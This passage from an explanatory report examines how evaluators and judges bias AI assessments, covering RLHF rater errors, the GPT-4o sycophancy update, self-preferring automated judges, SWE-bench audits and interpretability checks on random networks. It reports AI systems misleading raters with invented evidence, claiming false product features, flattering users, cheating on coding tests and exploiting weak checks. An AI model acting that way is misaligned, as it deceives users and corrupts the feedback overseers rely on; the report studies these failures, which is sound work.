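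On answers to real users' prompts, Fein and colleagues found that the reward models' scores also correlated with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues call this a bias towards familiar styles, but without a correct answer to check against, it is hard to rule out that some styles go with better answers.

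### Judging before or after the outcome

A better comparison would keep the task the same and change only whether the judge sees the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features for themselves. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it. Customers rated the chatbot either straight after the conversation or after seeing the simulated outcome of following its advice.

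They scored the real outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real outcome got worse and eventually fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and real outcomes both improved, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions was 8K.

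This supports the hypothesis, and it also points to a cause of bias that the laboratory experiments don't have. Training rewards the chatbot for whatever raises its ratings, so the chatbot learns to exploit anything the customer can't see. This pushes errors in one direction, so even a rater with no preference could end up systematically too generous. One weakness is that a language model simulated the customers whose ratings trained the chatbots. However, Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who had better outcomes and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome.

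*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early example in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from human raters who watched it on video. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball in a way that looked like a grasp, and raters rewarded it. Lang and Forré suggest estimating what raters believed they saw and treating their feedback as a judgment of that, rather than of what the hand actually did. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, so their feedback would have been useful if the developers had known about the mistake.

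### Training a model to persuade

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make people worse at judging a model. Besides the programs, they used questions about long stories, with two possible answers each. The model chose one and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The raters didn't know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

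| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but raters approved of them more often. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories.

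A later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on much of this. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left, and that the reward models didn't see the stories at all. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could be rewarded only for sounding correct.

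Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model but the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so withholding the evidence mostly produced guessing in that run. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the model that wrote programs.

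Critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products. They doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF, where paid raters supply the feedback. The experiment is still good evidence that people make many errors when they have little time.

### The GPT-4o update

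The best-known case of sycophancy in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

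OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and so did an experiment with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured it either. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

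The company had a lot of quick feedback, but it measured whether users liked an answer rather than whether the answer was good for them. As with the generous answer key, plentiful feedback on a proxy was misleading. The testers had much less evidence but were closer to the truth. Within two days of the full release, wider use had made the problem obvious.

### Do better checks just move the error?

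Programs that check answers may only move bias into the tests, not remove it. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests raters wrote, and its programs became harder to read. (Chandna and colleagues note that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, or word pieces, which may itself have encouraged dense code.) Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks are another sign that models will exploit tests.

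Even in mathematics, someone has to decide how a checker should recognise a correct answer. When the developers of Step 3.5 Flash used a language model instead of a standard program to check answers, their results in science and mathematics were 2.0 percent better on average. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) nevertheless recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, partly because models can exploit a learned reward model more easily than a program.

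The objection is right that a test contains human judgment. But Wen and colleagues could discover that the programs were wrong by running the other tests, and a developer who finds such a gap can close it for every future answer. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction. A checker for mathematics or code that rewards wrong answers is badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours flattery may be reproducing the raters' choices, as it is meant to. Running more tests can't fix that unless somebody first decides what the raters should have chosen.

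### Motive, shortcuts and time

Much of the bias seems to arise without a motive. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a story that would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, the raters were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They earned twice as much for a correct answer and had no obvious reason to want either model to do well. Limited time and reliance on a plausible argument are enough to explain their errors.

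Other shortcuts can have the same effect. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used questions that tempt people into known errors, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and didn't measure how often real raters do. A model trained on these choices gave the correct answer only 1.7 percent of the time, down from 42.4 percent before training, so it erred more often than the simulated raters did.

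A language model then estimated how likely each choice was to be biased, and suspicious choices received less weight. The trained model's accuracy rose to 67.6 percent, but the correction worked only for errors the language model could recognise. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than without the correction. For the four it identified less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

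*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also systematically change what paid raters reward. It treats this as a possibility to test and proposes a way to audit for it.

Motive is a more plausible explanation in the GPT-4o case than for paid raters, because the users giving a thumbs-up were the ones being flattered. A paid rater has less reason to enjoy hearing that a stranger is right. But users may also approve of agreeable answers because they already believe them. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask users and strangers with the same prior opinion to rate the same flattering answers, then repeat the test on questions where both groups know they will soon see the correct answer.

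## How much do evaluation scores depend on who or what grades them?

People make several judgments when they turn a model's behaviour into an evaluation score. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is a useful example because several groups have examined it closely. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model reads each problem's description and writes a patch, a change to the code that should fix the problem. A program then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, which the model can't see. A model whose patches pass on 300 problems scores 60 percent, and a reader may conclude that it can fix 60 percent of real software bugs.

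Running the tests takes no judgment, but the steps around it do. This table lists those steps roughly from best checked to worst. SWE-bench has no open-ended answers to grade, but evaluations of advice, writing or safety often do.

| Judgment | Example | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which transcripts are valid | Discarding a run in which the model found the human fix online | Reading the transcript |
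| How to grade an open answer | Deciding whether an explanation is correct | An expert's verdict, or a correct reference answer |
| What counts as success | Choosing the tests that a patch must pass | Engineers who look for good patches that fail and bad ones that pass |
| What the score shows | Concluding that AI can fix most bugs | Evidence from outside the benchmark |

A transcript often shows whether a run is valid. In the experiment behind METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent sometimes found the human-written fix online. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, excluded those runs, then read the agent's other attempts at the same problems and found a few more cases. Anyone with the transcripts could repeat that check. It is much harder to tell whether a model memorised a fix during training, because the transcript may contain no sign of it.

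### Grading with and without an answer key

An automated judge may have to grade answers to questions that it can't answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. Three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect using a human-checked reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13 percent of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they had to pick the better of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

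The researchers measured agreement between judges and analysts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the graders agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 90 percent of the time and would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, kappa is 0.8. The table shows the results for GPT-4o as a judge.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
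|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-checked answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without a good reference, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it had got wrong itself. These questions were presumably harder, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because with a correct reference GPT-4o judged answers to them almost as well as answers to the other questions. Current models are far better than GPT-4o and could answer many more of these questions, but evaluators also use them to grade harder questions, where the same problem can occur.

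Who wrote the reference made little difference, as long as it was correct. GPT-4o's own answers worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were right. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct answers. Wrong references can easily occur by accident too. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in MT-Bench, an established benchmark, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues took from it were wrong or inconsistent.

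A small model given the right answers can grade better than a stronger model without them. When judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B using human references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own references. But in the paired task, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Kappa counts errors in both directions, so it can't distinguish bias from noise. Krumdick and colleagues also measured how often judges accepted wrong answers. On average, judges did this more often for their own answers than for other models' answers, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or only their own. Human references reduced both the errors and the gap. This supports the within-area version of the hypothesis, because the judges and answers stayed the same and only the judges' access to correct answers changed.

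But the judge gets the reference before making a judgment, while feedback comes only afterward. The experiment shows that evidence helps a judge, but it doesn't show that expecting a later check would help. A later check also won't change how an automated judge grades unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions.

### Which way automated judges err

Most automated judges seem to err on the side of generosity. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Together they accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes, and even the strongest judges did so about twice as often. Every judge's most common error was overlooking that a task was unfinished.

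*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five automated judges with human experts and found four of them too generous. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was about 1 percent too strict. Grok 4.3 was only 2 percent too generous on average, but it missed the experts' scores by about 13 points on a typical answer, more than any other judge, so most of its error was noise.

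*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests that judges grade code leniently because clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments are easy to see, while noticing many defects requires working out what the program will do when it runs. The paper also points out that leniency shows up only where a human has scored the same work, and in its own evaluations humans scored only the code-quality tests. A developer who uses an automated judge to save money on human graders therefore has no way to find out how lenient it is.

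Some judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes one that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Human raters who had the official answers rated 72 percent of GPT-4o's answers correct. The judge rejected 15 percent of the correct answers but accepted only 3 percent of the incorrect ones. It tended to reject answers that were right but not specific enough. A judge that compares each answer closely with an official text could easily make this mistake, so the direction of the bias may depend on what the judge can compare answers with.

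### Judges that grade their own answers

Developers often use a model to grade its own answers or those of a closely related model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference for it. This suggests favouritism, though in other cases a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

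Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers then examined the questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86 percent of the time.

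Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right on 192 of 200 such problems, and it picks that answer every time. If it also picks its own answer on seven of the eight problems it gets wrong, then 192 of the 199 times it picks itself are correct, or 96.5 percent. A developer who looked only at that figure would miss that the judge rarely rejects its own wrong answers.

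A model that seems to prefer its own wrong answers may have misunderstood the question, in which case it may find other models' wrong answers convincing too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave an average of 35 percent of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 29 percent to other models' wrong answers, so only around 6 points of its apparent self-preference depended on who had written the answer. When they repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this comparison, confusion about the question explained an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

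The correction may be slightly too strong. If two models make the same mistake, the substitute is nearly a copy of the judge's own answer, and the comparison will hide some real self-preference. Some self-preference also remained after the correction. On a set of open-ended instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5 percent of its vote, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

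A judge that shares a model's misunderstandings will overrate that model whether or not it is also partial to it, so the difference between confusion and partiality may not matter much to someone reading the scores. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because hiding which model wrote an answer can't help a judge that can't identify the correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own mistakes less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this after controlling for confusion.

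If missing checks cause bias, self-preference should be stronger where no correct answer exists. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) allows a rough comparison. In the study, 12 judge models graded answers against lists of criteria. The paper divides how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

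| Benchmark | How the researchers establish the right verdict | Median ratio | Ratio for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | A program checks each instruction | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | The code passes or fails each test | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | Five automated judges vote | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Self-preference was strongest on programming tasks with a definite answer, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. But GPT-5's ratio of 20 partly reflects how seldom it was wrong about other models. A judge that wrongly passed 0.5 percent of other models' failures and 10 percent of its own would have the same ratio. On HealthBench, the vote used as ground truth included models related to most of the judges, so it may share their biases. Pombal and colleagues say this makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

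The judges also had to decide from reading the code whether it would pass. Only the researchers knew the right verdict, so the answer key did not help the judges. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment is a better test because it gave the judges the key.

Within HealthBench, the results fit the hypothesis better. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It shifted models' overall scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did. On the instruction-following benchmark, a vote among judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

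### Telling a judge what is at stake

Nobody knows whether automated judges have motives, but researchers can tell them what their verdicts will lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label each of 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under each of four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. The other three said, respectively, that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, and that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

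The largest shift in Gupta and colleagues' main results came from DeepSeek-R1-32B on subtly harmful answers. It called 33.1 percent of them unsafe when the instructions mentioned no consequences, but only 23.3 percent when they said high scores would lead to deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, since millions of people would use the model being judged, and they call the result a paradox. But deployment is also a reward for that model, so a judge that favoured it would be lenient here too.

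The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of answers judges flagged fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but the detailed results in their appendix show an average drop of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On HarmBench, the share fell in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, it fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in seven.

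It is also unclear whether the stakes caused the shift. The instructions that mentioned no consequences were one short sentence, and no version added an equally long remark about something harmless. Merely mentioning a safety evaluation might change a judge's verdicts. The three shifts for each set of answers also share one baseline, so if that baseline was strict by chance, all three would look lenient. Some shifts towards leniency were corrections, because some of the answers that judges stopped flagging were safe.

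On HarmBench, the judges' verdicts changed most on subtly harmful answers, which are the most open to interpretation. This fits the idea that motives influence judgments more when the question is ambiguous. However, judges already flagged almost none of the refusals and most of the blatantly harmful answers, so those verdicts had less room to change. To test whether the effect is stronger without feedback, researchers could repeat the experiment but first show half of the judges the correct verdicts on similar answers.

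A keyword search found no mention of the stakes in any of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. If the effect is real, reading a judge's explanations wouldn't reveal it.

### Code that passes the tests

Replacing the judge with a program avoids these problems, but the program may test only part of what people care about. In METR's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 problems from two large software projects. Its patches passed all the tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge into the project's code. Four of the 15 passed every test, but the reviewers estimated that a person would still need about 26 minutes to fix each one. The usual faults were missing documentation, poor formatting and too few new tests.

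The reviewers were METR's own staff and knew that an AI had written the patches, so they may have been harsher than the projects would have been. METR (2026) later addressed both problems by paying four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so even maintainers don't always reach the same decision about a patch.

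METR's figures imply that the AI models passed the tests on about 58 percent of problems and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23 percent. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided the second figure by 0.68, which raises it to 33 percent and leaves a gap of about 24 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 0.68, which is based on only 47 human patches. The true value could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.81, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

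The test score is therefore biased upwards as an estimate of how many patches a project would accept. It may still be a fair estimate of something narrower, such as whether the code does what the tests require. Many of the rejections concerned style and project standards, although maintainers also found patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better, and none of the models it tested is recent.

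### Tests that reject good code

Another audit of the same benchmark found errors in the opposite direction. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. In one case, a patch could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the model would have had to guess.

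OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such flaws. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 remained. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they had many failed attempts to examine. Careful reviewers can evidently miss many flaws when they judge a test before anyone has tried to pass it.

The two audits found opposite errors partly because they reviewed different cases. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so they could find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's engineers reviewed problems that a model kept failing, so they were likely to find tests that were too strict. Neither figure alone shows whether the overall score is too high or too low.

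The audits' results also differ where they overlap. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. That is fewer than one might expect if unfair tests were as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, but a problem can have an unfair test without every failed patch being good, and maintainers may reject a working patch because of its style.

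OpenAI also found that models had memorised parts of the benchmark, which pushes scores up. Its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve fairly. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a feature from a later version of the software. The tests required that feature, but the task description didn't.

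OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70 percent, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed.

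People can at least inspect these flaws, as they can the gaps in the tests that Wen and colleagues used. Engineers can point to the line in a test that requires an unmentioned function name, and others can check that they are right.

### What the score is taken to show

The last step is to infer an ability, such as reasoning or harmlessness, from a score. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence of what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

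| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Compare at least some answers with an exact correct answer | 81.3% |
| Use an automated judge for at least some answers | 17.1% |
| Use human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Most of these benchmarks checked individual answers well, but almost half offered no evidence that the total score measured what it was supposed to. Among those that defined their subject, 47.8 percent used a definition that experts contest. Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often use contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". People can disagree about whether a model is harmless even when they agree on all its scores.

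This is evidence of weak checks rather than bias, since a benchmark without validity evidence may still measure the right thing. The evidence in the other half varies in quality, because Bean and colleagues accepted as evidence arguments that a benchmark's design reflects what users want. Their review also depends on judgment, and when two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review covers papers up to 2024, so practice may have changed since.

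METR's work with maintainers is one test that could prove such a claim wrong. Few safety evaluations have an equivalent, because no maintainer can tell whether a model will remain harmless. Combining many safety scores to judge a whole system raises further problems.

### Who grades a laboratory's own evaluations?

OpenAI publishes benchmark results with each new model and says these results inform its decisions about safety and deployment, so its staff have a stake in some of the scores they produce. This could lead them to grade too generously, but they may also want to find a danger before the public does, and they know more about the model than most outsiders.

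Outside reviewers assess some models before release. METR (2025) reports that it did so for the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that it contributed to OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b. If an outside assessment is more worrying than the developer's own, the developer may have been biased, but the two may also have run different tests or set different standards. To isolate the effect of having a stake in the result, both groups need to grade the same material.

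OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro comes fairly close to this, although it concerns the quality of coding tasks, not the safety of a model. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. An OpenAI researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them to be broken, while a panel of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the researcher and agents.

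The difference is at most a hint that graders with a stake in the result are more lenient. Weak tests inflate scores, so a developer's staff might have a reason to overlook them. But the engineers also reported more faults in general, and the two groups worked in different ways. The engineers were also working for OpenAI, which chose to publish their higher figure.

A laboratory could test for a conflict of interest directly by giving the same safety transcripts, some from its own models and some from a competitor's, to its own staff and to outsiders. It would tell half of each group which company's model produced each transcript. If knowing this made the staff more generous to their own company's models but had no such effect on the outsiders, the staff's greater expertise couldn't explain the difference. None of the studies described here ran this test. METR hid each patch's author from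 its maintainers, but the maintainers had no stake in any of the models.

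## How do interpretability claims fare when the right answer is known?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers make claims about what these numbers mean. A claim may be about a neuron (a single unit of the network), a direction (a weighted combination of activations) or a circuit (connected parts that do a job together). It may concern what that part represents, such as "this direction stands for deception", or what it causes, such as "this circuit makes the model refuse dangerous requests".

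Researchers commonly use four kinds of check. This table applies them to a feature labelled "deception" and lists them roughly from easiest to hardest for a false label to pass.

| Check | A pass | How a false label could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible examples | The texts that activate the feature most are about lying | People can see a theme in almost any handful of texts |
| Predicting activity | Someone who knows only the label can predict which new texts activate the feature | The feature may respond to the word "lie", whether or not anyone is lying |
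| Intervention | Strengthening the feature makes the model lie more | A strong push may disrupt the model in other ways |
| Usefulness on a task | The feature catches lies better than simpler methods do | The lies in the test may have something else in common, such as their length |

None of these checks compares the label with a known right answer. Researchers can create one by planting something in a network, then test whether their tools find it. They can also run their tools on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing.

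### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' learned parameters with random ones, and the maps could still look plausible, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews many such tests. A method that mostly traces edges, for example, will outline the bird in a photo whatever the classifier has learned, and that outline will look like a convincing explanation for the label "bird".

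The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time turned up spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photos. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with all its parameters randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the random activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). About 50 of every 1,000 such comparisons on pure noise should pass that threshold, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons fixes this.

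Other false findings are too large to be due to chance. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a review's sentiment, from a model's activations. Probes can do well even on a random network, because it still turns "dreadful" into the same numbers every time, and a probe can learn that those numbers go with bad reviews. If a probe is right 70 percent of the time on the trained network and 65 percent on a randomised one, it beats guessing by 20 points, but training the network accounts for only 5 of them. Even those 5 points would show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

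The paper recommends repeating an analysis on randomised copies of the network. If training made no difference, the chance that the real network would beat all 20 copies is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Researchers can do this with large models too, because it requires no retraining and some controls take at most one extra run of the model.

### Good descriptions of random features

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether good descriptions show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, in *Automated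 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made randomised versions of each, including some that kept the average size and spread of the original parameters. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of every version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. They gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, texts that activated a feature and had it write a description of the feature. They then gave it new examples with certain words marked and had it predict, from the description alone, whether those were the words that activated the feature.

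As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model new random numbers in place of each word, so a repeated word had different numbers each time.

| Version | How well descriptions predicted activity | Variety of words activating a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well | Grew in later layers |
| Randomised | About as well, in the larger models | Low, with no such growth |
| Fresh random numbers for each word | Near chance | High throughout |

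In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower. An earlier study of one-layer networks had also found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones. The check was therefore less informative on larger networks than its early success on small ones suggested.

The descriptions of random features may well have been correct. A random network has features that respond to "river" and little else, and "responds to the word river" accurately describes such a feature. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words activated each feature, which ordinary description scores don't measure.

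They think sparse autoencoders find more than artefacts, and they say some features of trained models clearly come from learning. They also mention a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Language may be unusual because most words are rare and each already carries a meaning, so a random network can pass on a lot of structure that it didn't create.

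### What a score is compared with

Another common score measures how much of a model's ability survives when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. They measure the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts the next word better, and compare the damage with what happens when they replace the activations with zeros:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with copy) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

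If the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.5 with the copy and 12 with zeros, the share recovered is 95 percent. Zeros damage the model so much that almost any copy would score well on this measure, and the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may still be a serious loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A commenter who largely agreed said that comparing with zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers".

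Usefulness is a harder test when a method is compared with strong alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model, which means pushing its answers towards a chosen concept. Researchers can do this by strengthening a feature or by asking the model in the prompt. In tests on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, prompting worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives.

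That verdict was partly too harsh. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines and come close to the benchmark's reference results for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute. So a negative result can also reflect how researchers used a tool. Comparing steering methods also can't establish whether a feature's label is right, because asking a model to talk about bridges may work better than strengthening its bridge feature even if that feature does stand for bridges.

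Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now tries to solve safety problems directly and measures progress on proxy tasks with clear results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team lead Neel Nanda describes a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

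Testing an explanation's usefulness on a proxy task gives the team more feedback than asking whether the explanation seems right. But a method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason, much as Emma's experiments kept producing a number that measured something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues that tests of usefulness need random controls and margins of error too.

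### When several explanations fit

Switching off part of a network may not reveal what that part does, because networks often have several parts that can do the same job. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests as long as either of two parts, A or B, is working.

| Parts working | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

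A researcher who switches off A sees no change and may conclude that A has nothing to do with refusal. Another who removes everything except A sees the model refuse and may conclude that A is *the* refusal circuit. A third who starts with B will reach the same conclusion about B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour without unnecessary parts, so looking for the simplest accurate explanation doesn't decide between them.

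Testing all four combinations fully explains this example. Twenty interchangeable parts would have more than a million combinations, and switching off one part at a time would reveal nothing. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even among circuits that were both accurate and minimal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they also found such explanations for random networks.

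Interventions can also make a wrong explanation look right. Changing some activations may open a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The output can then change as the researcher predicted even though the explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour is wrong.

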